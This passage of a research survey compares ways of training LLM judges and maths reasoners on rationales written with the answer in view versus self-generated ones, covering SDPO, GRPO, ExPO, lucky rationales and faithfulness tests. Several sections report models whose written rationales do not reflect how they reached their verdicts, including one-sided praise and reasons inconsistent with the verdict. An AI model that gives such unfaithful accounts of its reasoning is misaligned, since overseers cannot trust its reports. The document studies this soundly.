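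With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO raised the AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0% and the AMC23 score from 89.3% to 91.1%. It also slightly increased response length and the number of uncertainty words. SDPO with the full solution sharply reduced both response length and uncertainty words, and performance fell by about 40% on AIME24 and 15% on AMC23. During training, SDPO's score dropped at first and then recovered, but stayed below GRPO's. Giving the teacher only the write-up reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

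An example of this kind of mistake comes from an AIME24 problem, which asks how many ways a two-by-three grid can be filled with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The model trained with SDPO worked out that the top row's digits must sum to 8 and that the digits in each column must sum to 9. It then counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000, leaving out the condition on the top row. It tested only the example printed in the problem, which satisfied every condition. The model trained with GRPO kept the condition, double-checked its steps, tried more examples and reached the correct answer, 45.

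The amount of harm depended on the starting model. Qwen3-8B can be set to write a long block of thinking before its answer. With thinking on, SDPO's decline was about 12%, compared with about 46% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote much shorter responses and expressed less doubt even before training. In this setting, SDPO raised its AMC23 score from 67% to 73% but lowered its AIME24 score from 25% to 23%, while GRPO made large gains on both.

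The experiment most similar to the comparison of the two judges used Qwen3-8B with thinking on and a teacher that saw only the write-up. SDPO and GRPO reached similar scores in training, but the SDPO model got steadily worse on AIME24 as training continued. As with Mahan and colleagues' rationalised judge, performance on the training distribution did not reveal the problem.

Learning rates differed here too, with Kim and colleagues using $10^{-5}$ for SDPO and $10^{-6}$ for GRPO. When they lowered SDPO's rate to $10^{-6}$, the model declined more slowly but eventually reached the same behaviour, so in this setting the higher rate affected how fast the model declined more than how far.

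They also tested uncertainty directly by adding a penalty to GRPO. Whenever the model wrote one of the ten words, they set the training signal at that token to

$$\tilde{A}_t = \min(A_t, -0.5),$$

where $A_t$ is the usual signal, positive for responses that did better than the others in their group. This discouraged the word even in correct responses. The model wrote shorter responses and scored lower than with ordinary GRPO, though the decline was smaller than under SDPO.

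This is the best evidence that losing expressions of doubt can make reasoning worse, since the penalty involved no hint. But the penalty again shortened the responses, and penalising any ten common words might disrupt a model's reasoning. A comparison with ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the decline comes from losing expressions of doubt.

The models also became less uncertain after SDPO. In the DeepSeek model, entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one token, fell from 0.378 to 0.248 after SDPO but rose to 0.401 after GRPO. If hinted text affects judges similarly, a judge's repeated rationales should become more alike, so a majority vote would correct fewer errors.

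### Narrow tasks hide the loss

Self-distillation does not always reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues note that in earlier work on chemistry, tool use and coding, SDPO scored higher than GRPO, with shorter responses and fewer expressions of doubt. They attribute the mixed results to differences in how varied the tasks are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and its test questions come from the same set. In coding, the model was trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with some test cases held back.

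To check this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on between 1 and 512 maths problems using SDPO and GRPO. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores while making responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, shortening the responses began to hold back its training score. On unfamiliar problems, the smallest training sets did the most harm, and even the full dataset left SDPO below the untrained model. GRPO improved on unfamiliar problems as the training set grew.

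A model trained on only a few kinds of problem can learn to solve each one directly, without needing to express doubt. Its shorter reasoning then looks like an improvement until the problems change. This could explain why the judges score well in domain but poorly out of domain, though it is hard to say whether a preference dataset counts as narrow. UltraFeedback covers varied requests, but judges trained on it always perform the same comparison and learn from labels that share the same patterns.

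### The part of the mismatch that remains

Sampling from the student removes one mismatch between training and use. With answer-conditioned text, a model is trained to continue sentences produced by a writer that was shown the answer, but at test time it has to continue its own. In self-distillation, it is trained on its own sentences. However, the teacher's guidance on what to write next still depends on the answer, and the student has to follow it without knowing the answer.

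As with fine-tuning on rationalised text, the best the student can do is to match an average over the possible hints. If $D$ is the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi)$, the average at each position is

$$\pi(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, \pi_T(r_t \mid x, h, r_{<t}).$$

The text so far doesn't change the weights $P(h \mid x)$, because the student wrote it without seeing $h$.

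For a judge, $h$ would be the label. Suppose a judge has written a neutral opening sentence and would name a winner next with probability 10%. A teacher that knows the label would name the labelled winner with probability 70% and otherwise continue comparing. If 60% of items like this one have label A, averaging over the labels gives the student a target of naming A with probability 42%, naming B with probability 28% and continuing to compare with probability 30%. The judge learns to announce a verdict at this point seven times as often, without having done any more reasoning. Early commitment can therefore pass from teacher to student even when the student writes all the text. Qiu and Agarwal cite work by Zhu and colleagues that attributes self-distillation's failures in maths to the same averaging.

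Repeating the process can make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues got better results from a teacher fixed at the starting model than from one gradually updated to match the student. As the student became more confident, so did the updated teacher, which then trained the student to be more confident still. Mahan and colleagues' rationalised judge probably wrote its own hinted rationales in each new round, so a similar loop could have contributed to its growing losses.

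### Gains that did not need the solution

Self-distillation may improve a model for reasons other than the teacher seeing the solution. If a Qwen3 teacher has thinking mode on and its student has it off, the student may just be learning the teacher's longer style of reasoning. Kim and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues used this setup. Qiu and Agarwal separated the two effects by comparing a teacher that saw the solution with one that saw only the problem.

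Each student trained once on 3,200 problems, in 100 updates. The scores below are for students that had thinking turned off in both training and testing, with teachers that had it turned on. Each score is an average percentage over five recent competitions.

| Model size | Untrained | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher saw only the problem | Advantage without the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8.67 | 8.51 | 9.87 | 1.36 |
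| 4B | 16.08 | 28.66 | 43.87 | 15.21 |
| 8B | 18.35 | 36.07 | 44.67 | 8.60 |

At 4B and 8B, most or all of the gain could be achieved without the solution, and by the end of training, including it led to worse results than leaving it out. The difference at 1.7B is too small to distinguish from chance.

These figures depend on when and how the students took the tests. After 20 updates, students whose teacher had the solution scored higher at all three sizes, by 1.0 to 1.9 points. When students took the final test with thinking on, the two groups scored nearly the same at 4B and 8B, and the group whose teacher had the solution scored 2.6 points higher at 1.7B. Each condition had only three runs, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

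Qiu and Agarwal use the term *reasoning arbitrage* for this pattern, in which the student learns to do with thinking off some of what the same model could already do with thinking on. The untrained 4B model scores about 60% with thinking on, so a rise from 16% to 44% with thinking off doesn't require any new ability. They couldn't make the same comparison with thinking on for both teacher and student, because a teacher that sees only the problem would then be identical to the student and teach it nothing.

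The audit also tested how seeing the solution affects the teacher. On problems that the models had failed in all twelve attempts, the solution raised accuracy from under 3% to between 41% and 64%, whereas a solution to a different problem barely helped. Among the better responses that a second model confirmed, a third closely reproduced the supplied solution and fewer than half justified their own steps, so much of the improvement did not come from independent reasoning.

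Knowing the solution did not make the teacher good at finding mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal showed it pairs of partial solutions, one cut off before an error and one after, and asked whether each was correct so far. When the teacher could see the solution, it flagged only 13% to 26% of the partial solutions that contained an error. It judged both members of a pair correctly at most 13% of the time, which was not reliably better than when it saw only the problem. In most settings, the teacher's token scores also barely distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones.

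This weakness matters for judges because much of their work is finding errors. DeepSeek-GRM became far more accurate when it had the correct answer at test time, but it could often judge just by matching final answers to that reference. A rationaliser with a reference solution could reach the right verdict the same way and still explain poorly where the losing answer went wrong.

### Methods that gain from showing the answer

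Other researchers report that answer-conditioned text helps. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to explain a known final answer and trained it on its explanations. They argue that a useful training example should be probable under the current model and should make the correct answer more likely. Solutions by human experts often fail the first requirement, and the model's own failed attempts fail the second. An explanation the model writes after seeing the final answer can satisfy both.

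Part of their argument is a short calculation. Let $f(r) = p(a^\star \mid x, r)$ be the chance that reasoning $r$ leads to the correct answer $a^\star$. If conditioning on the answer follows Bayes' rule, the average chance among the conditioned explanations is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(r)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(r)]} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[f(r)],$$

where the expectations are over the model's ordinary reasoning. If half of that reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and half succeeds 10% of the time, the average rises from 50% to 82%. A model with the answer in its prompt doesn't exactly follow Bayes' rule, so Zhou and colleagues also checked the text. Its own explanations were much more probable under the model than expert solutions were, and GPT-4o judged that they contained more correct steps than its ordinary attempts.

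Their main result comes from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added a term to GRPO that trains the model on its explanations while it keeps learning from its own attempts without hints. The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems that each version solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 91 | 77 | 39 | 2 |
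| GRPO with expert solutions | 95 | 83 | 65 | 12 |
| GRPO with the model's explanations | 96 | 86 | 76 | 23 |

The explanations helped most on the two hardest levels, where they added 37 and 21 points to GRPO's scores. The untrained model solved only 9% of the hardest problems with 128 attempts at each. STaR introduced rationalisation so that a model could learn from problems it usually fails.

Explanations also did better than expert solutions as the preferred texts in DPO in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was a Llama model on MATH, where expert solutions scored 53.6% and explanations 50.2% when training used fresh samples. Writing new explanations as the model changed usually improved the results further. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that updating the teacher was harmful, but Zhou and colleagues also refreshed the rejected texts and tested the models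 on the same benchmarks they had trained on.

*ExPO* therefore supports hints mainly as a way to learn hard in-domain problems. Its models saw only the final answer, started from ordinary chat models and, in the GRPO experiments, kept training on unhinted attempts. All three should limit the loss of doubt. In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning*, discussed earlier, an even mixture of hinted and unhinted text beat mostly hinted text, which also favours combining the two.

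A solution can also help out of domain if the teacher's targets are better. Purified OPSD, a variant from Shen and colleagues, reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the teacher's targets close to those the original model produces without a solution. Qiu and Agarwal compared it with standard self-distillation, with thinking on for both teacher and student. After 100 updates, the standard method left Qwen3 models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting scores on the five competitions, while the purified method left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above. In this setting, a teacher without the solution would have produced no change, so the improvement must depend somehow on the solution.

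### On-policy data and forgetting

These experiments also show that on-policy data is not enough to protect a model from losing abilities it already has. In self-distillation, the student writes all the training text, yet it can still lose accuracy. *Retaining by Doing* and Joshi and colleagues disagree about how much on-policy data protects against forgetting other tasks.

Qiu and Agarwal's cleanest test of this used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. They kept the loss the same and changed only the teacher's targets. The model started at 55.8% on the five competitions. Standard targets lowered its score to 52.4%, and purified targets raised it to 58.5%. The ordering was the same in all three runs. On coding tasks, a Qwen3-4B student trained with the standard method improved at first, then lost accuracy as more of its responses reached the length limit.

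Training on a fixed set of self-written text also doesn't have to cause much loss. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their model on its own unhinted responses, its score on every test changed by less than four points. Together, these results suggest that a model retains more when both its training text and its targets are close to what it would produce without the answer. However, the experiments measured lost ability in maths and coding after training in those same fields, and didn't test whether the models forgot unrelated skills.

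Shenfeld and colleagues apply self-distillation to continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without losing old ones. According to Qiu and Agarwal, the teacher in this method sees a demonstration, and its weights follow a running average. A judge could learn from worked comparisons in a similar way, but whether it would stay accurate on other kinds of judging is untested.

### From maths solutions to verdicts

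The result most relevant to judges is that training a model on its own text can harm it if it wrote that text with the solution in view. This weakens any explanation of the judge gap that relies only on a foreign writing style or mistaken labels. It doesn't show that lost uncertainty caused the gap, because the models in these experiments saw a solution, which can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, while a judge's label carries at most one bit.

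In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model kept most of its uncertainty words even when it was shown a 640-token write-up that included the final answer. Qiu and Agarwal describe a similar finding by Kaur and colleagues, in which a full solution harmed thinking models more than the final answer alone did. On this evidence, telling a judge which answer won should suppress less doubt than showing a solver the whole derivation.

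The wording of the prompt may matter more for judges. Kim and colleagues asked the model to solve the original problem correctly, so it still had a reason to work through the steps. Mahan and colleagues asked their rationaliser to explain why one response was better, which calls for a one-sided defence however little information the label contains. Researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the request by giving the same model the same label and asking it once to defend the verdict and once to compare both answers before naming the winner.

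The judge in the direct comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also had less expressed doubt to lose. It is an ordinary chat model that writes short rationales, unlike a thinking model that expresses doubt nearly two hundred times in one response. Losing that doubt is more plausibly a danger for recent judges built from thinking models. For such judges, *Think-RM* found that training on longer reasoning with more second thoughts gave better results.

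Outcome rewards may also discourage careless reasoning less in judges than in maths models, because a judge can more easily guess the right answer. If careful reasoning solves a maths problem 90% of the time and careless reasoning solves it 10% of the time, a filter for correct answers favours careful reasoning by nine to one. If a judge's careful verdicts are also right 90% of the time but its careless ones are right half the time, the ratio falls to 1.8 to one.

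## What the rationales themselves show

Researchers have to examine a judge's rationales to tell whether it reasons well and whether its reasoning affects its verdict, because accuracy alone can't show either. Zelikman and colleagues examined STaR's rationales for commonsense questions and collected faulty ones that still reached the right answer.

### Empty arguments for right answers

A common fault was claiming that the question implied the answer. For example, one question asks what someone might get from learning about science. The model's argument, paraphrased in the table, would equally support "appreciation of nature", another of the options. The argument about atlases comes from the worked examples that Zelikman and colleagues gave the model, and the two arguments about judging are invented.

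| | Asserts that the answer fits | Checks that the answer fits |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | The answer must be something people get from learning about science. Learning about science increases knowledge. So the answer is "increased knowledge". | Satellite navigation replaced something that did the same job, which is to give directions. Atlases gave directions. So the answer is "atlas". |
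| Judging the answers about ocean animals | The better answer is the one that serves the user best. A serves the user best. So A is better. | The user asked for two species. A names two and B names three. So A is better. |

Zelikman and colleagues don't separate the faulty rationales written with a hint from those written without one, so we can't tell from their examples which method produces more of them. Bootstrapping alone can still produce them. When asked what happens in a museum with narrow halls, one of their models trained without rationalisation wrote about sore feet, which was a different option, and about feeling cramped, then gave the right answer, "crowding".

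Bootstrapping improved the rationales overall. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that this model had answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the rationales. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the rationale from after training above the one from before. Zelikman and colleagues did not run a matching test on a model trained with hints.

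Zelikman and colleagues also warn that "training on bad or irrelevant reasoning prevents generalization". They were explaining why extra, more random attempts had produced worse models. Those attempts used no hint, so the warning applies most directly to bootstrapping.

### Lucky rationales

A lucky rationale reaches the right verdict without giving a sound reason for it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such rationales are by comparing judges' critiques of HelpSteer3 answer pairs with human-written critiques. The table gives the share of right verdicts that came with a flawed critique.

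| Judge | Right verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 44% |

In one example, the judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It wrote that both were factually correct and preferred A for its structure. The human annotator also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors. Cases where the preferences matched but the reasons differed were very rare on maths problems, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right number.

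The percentages depend on an automated comparison by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand, and versions of this comparison agreed with 39 to 46 of the labels. When Gemini assessed the critiques without a human critique to compare against, it agreed with 36. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, agreed with only 24, so a study that relies on a model to grade rationales needs to check the grader first.

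Drawing more samples can make the problem worse. Suppose again that a judge settles 60 pairs out of 100 and guesses on the other 40. With one sample per pair, a quarter of the rationales that pass the filter come from lucky guesses. If developers draw four samples per pair and keep one rationale with the right verdict whenever there is one, they will keep one for about 94% of the guessed pairs, because four guesses are all wrong only one time in 16. The lucky share then rises to $37.5/97.5$, or 38%.

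DPO depends even more on guesses because it needs one right and one wrong rationale per item. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on the 60 pairs it can assess. With two rationales sampled per pair, those 60 yield about 11 training pairs and the 40 guessed ones yield 20, so nearly two-thirds of the DPO data comes from guesses. Yet the judge that Mahan and colleagues trained this way generalised best.

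One possible reason is that random guesses partly cancel out under DPO. If luck alone decides which rationale is right, no way of arguing is consistently preferred, so DPO has little to reinforce. SFT trains the judge to imitate lucky rationales because it has no rejected ones to offset them. The guesses don't cancel out under DPO if they follow a cue that predicts the label in-domain, such as length, because DPO then reinforces arguments that rely on the cue.

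### Agreement with human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how many of the reasons people gave also appear in a judge's rationale. The researchers sampled 250 HelpSteer3 examples from each of four domains, had GPT-5 split the human explanations into separate reasons, and kept examples with three to seven reasons. Each judge listed its five main reasons and gave a verdict. Another model then matched each of the judge's reasons to at most one human reason, so that a vague remark couldn't count several times.

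Let $R_k$ be the set of human reasons for item $k$, and let $s_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, be how well the judge's reason $j$ matches human reason $i$. Over $N$ items, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|R_k|}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij},$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching. A judge that finds three of four human reasons scores 0.75 on that item.

Judges with similar accuracy could differ widely on this score. OpenAI's o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3. On one item, a user asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models correctly chose answer B. o3 identified that A broke the limit and left out the product's name, and it matched three of the four human reasons. o3-mini matched none of them. It gave B credit for its emoji and for a heading that claimed to respect the limit, but did not check the length.

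Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. A valid reason that no annotator mentioned gets no credit, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasoning was wrong. The ranking seems fairly stable. A different matching model gave nearly identical scores, and the order of the models was similar on creative-writing examples that other people had annotated.

The researchers then trained two judges with reinforcement learning, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with the combined reward for verdict and reasons. The scores are percentages.

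| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The added reward raised scores by 9.1 and 6.3 points on JudgeBench and by 3.1 and 2.2 points on RM-Bench. The training data came from HelpSteer3, so better reasons appear to have helped the judges on unfamiliar tests.

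Training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse. Agreement with human reasons fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1 to check the reasons for common flaws. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict reward, but fell to 0.05% under the combined one. The researchers suggest that the judge trained on verdicts alone often picks a winner and then praises it.

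This complicates the contrast between rationalisation and bootstrapping. We would expect one-sided praise from a writer told to defend a label, but this judge, like a bootstrapped one, never saw a label. A judge can therefore develop a habit of one-sided praise without a hint, at least under prolonged reinforcement learning.

When the researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning, because the reward didn't depend on the verdict. A judge's reasons can therefore resemble human ones without supporting its verdict.

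### Filters that check more than the verdict

An earlier remedy for lucky rationales was to test each one with follow-up questions. In *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) did this for multiple-choice problems. They had a model write 16 rationales per problem without a hint, then showed it each rationale again and asked, for each option, whether it was correct. They trained only on rationales that led to the right answer and to enough correct replies to the follow-up questions.

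This raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points over filtering by the answer alone on three datasets with two base models, even though it left less training data. A further stage of DPO, which also used the extra questions to choose preferred rationales, raised the Llama 3 model's accuracy from 66.1% to 69.5% on ReClor, a logical reasoning test. However, the same model did better on ReClor without rationales, scoring 77.4% when Lee and colleagues trained it on labels alone.

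STaR with hints also scored 1.0 to 8.5 points below the unhinted version, which filtered rationales by answer alone. This gap is not clear evidence against rationalisation, because the unhinted version could also keep several different rationales per problem, while STaR normally draws only one.

Developers would learn less about judges from the extra questions. If a rationale favours one wrong option out of five, the model will wrongly accept that option, wrongly reject the right one and correctly reject the other three. About 60% of the wrong rationales on commonsense questions did lead to exactly three correct replies. With two answers, the questions become "Is A better?" and "Is B better?", and any clear argument for one side leads the model to get both right or both wrong. The filter would catch a rationale that doesn't support its verdict, but it would pass a confident one-sided defence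 of the label, which a rationaliser can supply.

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes DeCert, a check designed for judges. It scores a rationale on whether its claims are true and follow from one another, whether it covers the important differences, and whether it contains enough to support the verdict. It needs no human-written explanation.

The third score treats a criterion that the rationale ignores as unknown, not as a tie. For general requests, the criteria and weights are correctness (0.30), instruction following (0.30), completeness (0.25) and clarity (0.15). The rationale places each criterion $k$ in an interval $[L_k, U_k]$ between −1 (B is better) and 1 (A is better). With weights $\omega_k$, the minimum support for a verdict in favour of A is

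$$\sum_k \omega_k L_k.$$

In the ocean example, suppose the rationale establishes that both answers are correct and that A follows the instruction better, but doesn't cover completeness or clarity. The support is $0 + 0.30 - 0.25 - 0.15 = -0.10$, so the verdict doesn't yet follow. If the rationale also establishes that both answers are equally clear, the support rises to 0.05, and A wins even if B has the largest advantage in completeness that the scale allows.

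Sun and colleagues used these scores to build DPO pairs from two rationales that reached the same correct verdict, so the judge learns from these pairs only which rationale is better. Adding them raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both answer orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs were these same-verdict pairs, so the larger training set may account for some of the gain.

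### Cutting and replacing the text

A sound rationale may still have no influence on the verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes correct reasoning from faithful reasoning, which accurately records how the model reached its answer. A rationale can be correct but unfaithful, or it can accurately record a mistake. Researchers can't tell whether it is faithful just by reading it, so they have to test it by intervention.

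To test for early commitment, they can stop the rationale after its first sentence, force a verdict, and record how often it matches the final one. Since there are only two verdicts, half of the matches could be chance. If a share $f$ of verdicts is already fixed at that point and the rest match half the time, the match rate is

$$m = f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = 2m - 1.$$

A match rate of 95% would mean that 90% of verdicts were fixed, and a rate of 60% would mean that 20% were. Researchers would also need the match rate with no rationale, because a judge can decide easy pairs without one.

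Another method is to replace the rationale with one for the other answer and see whether the verdict changes. This can mislead if the replacement includes a verdict. A judge that states its verdict first and then repeats it would follow the replacement every time. It would appear to depend strongly on the reasoning, even though it had only copied the verdict. A better replacement would argue for the other answer but leave out the verdict.

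No one appears to have published either test on trained reasoning judges. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who changed one candidate answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue no longer applied, then checked whether the new rationale reflected the change. With DeCert training, the Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated the outdated claim in 11.1%, down from 34.0%.

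These rationales track the evidence more closely, but the verdict might still not depend on them, because the judge can reread the edited answer when it gives its verdict, whatever it has just written. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish that the rationales reflect how the judge actually decides.

### When answer order decides the verdict

Swapping the order of the two answers can also expose a rationale that doesn't determine the verdict. The better answer stays the same, so a judge that prefers a different answer after the swap has written a rationale for the wrong one in one of the two orders. Sun and colleagues ran this test on HelpSteer3 with judges that included GRAM-R² and Con-J, both trained on rationales written with a label in view.

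| Judge | Accuracy in the original order | Same winner after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| Con-J | 66.2% | 69.9% |
| GRAM-R² | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DeCert | 73.0% | 74.2% |

GRAM-R² was almost as accurate as the Llama judge trained with DeCert, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict more often, on nearly a third of the pairs. Each time, it wrote a rationale for whichever answer the order favoured. The hint may not be the cause, because the untrained Llama model changed its verdict even more often.

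The same evaluation gives GRAM-R² an RM-Bench score of 69.8%, much lower than the 85.7% its developers reported. Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from the prompt or the model version. They trained a Llama judge on unhinted samples selected only by verdict, and it scored 63.3%. GRAM-R² still scored higher, but it learned from far more data. It is therefore still evidence that a judge trained on hinted rationales can transfer, but weaker evidence than its own paper suggests.

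### Signals inside the judge

Researchers can also look for the verdict in the model's internal states before the model writes it. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports how well one signal separates positive from negative cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal scored 0.741 after the model had read a candidate answer but before it read the request to judge it, 0.812 after the request, and 0.818 just before the verdict. Artificially strengthening the signal pushed the model towards a positive verdict. Much of a judgement can therefore form while the model is still reading.

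For a reasoning judge, researchers could take this measurement after every sentence of the rationale. A signal that is strong from the start and barely grows would suggest that the reasoning adds little, although being able to predict the verdict early doesn't prove that it was already fixed. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of 50 judges, distinguishes between what a probe can read from internal states and what causes the verdict. Across 39 of the judges, the network depth at which the decision took effect was almost unrelated to how much a probe gained (correlation 0.06).

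*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies a related test to legal decisions. It keeps the facts of a case fixed, changes the legal provision that the model must apply, and checks whether the model's internal decision settles before the reasoning first names the provision. In the cases observed, the reasoning named the provision before the decision settled. This is weak evidence that the models used the provision, because they typically restated it in their opening sentence. A judge that starts by saying it will assess accuracy could pass the same test without assessing anything. Cases where the two provisions require different outcomes provide cleaner evidence.

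### Showing the writer a false label

None of these experiments compares a rationalised judge with a bootstrapped one from the same base model. They also do not show how a label changes the rationales a writer produces, which is the step where the two methods differ.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, come closest to testing that step. They asked models to compare two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older extractive program. They kept the summaries the same but hid the sources, labelled them truthfully, switched the labels or attached an uninformative badge. Both verdicts and explanations shifted substantially towards the labels. To separate the two effects, the researchers also measured how much an explanation changed when its verdict did not. The models were steadier when they had to write notes with quotations on each criterion before scoring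 the summaries and could not revise those notes.

Those labels described where a summary came from, not which one was better, but the same design could test a rationaliser. Researchers could have it write one rationale for a pair given the right label and another given the wrong one, then remove every mention of the winner from both. A second model, which hasn't seen the label, would read the answers and choose the more convincing rationale. If this model chose the one written for the right label only half the time, the rationales would contain no usable evidence about which answer was better, and a judge trained on them could learn only their style.
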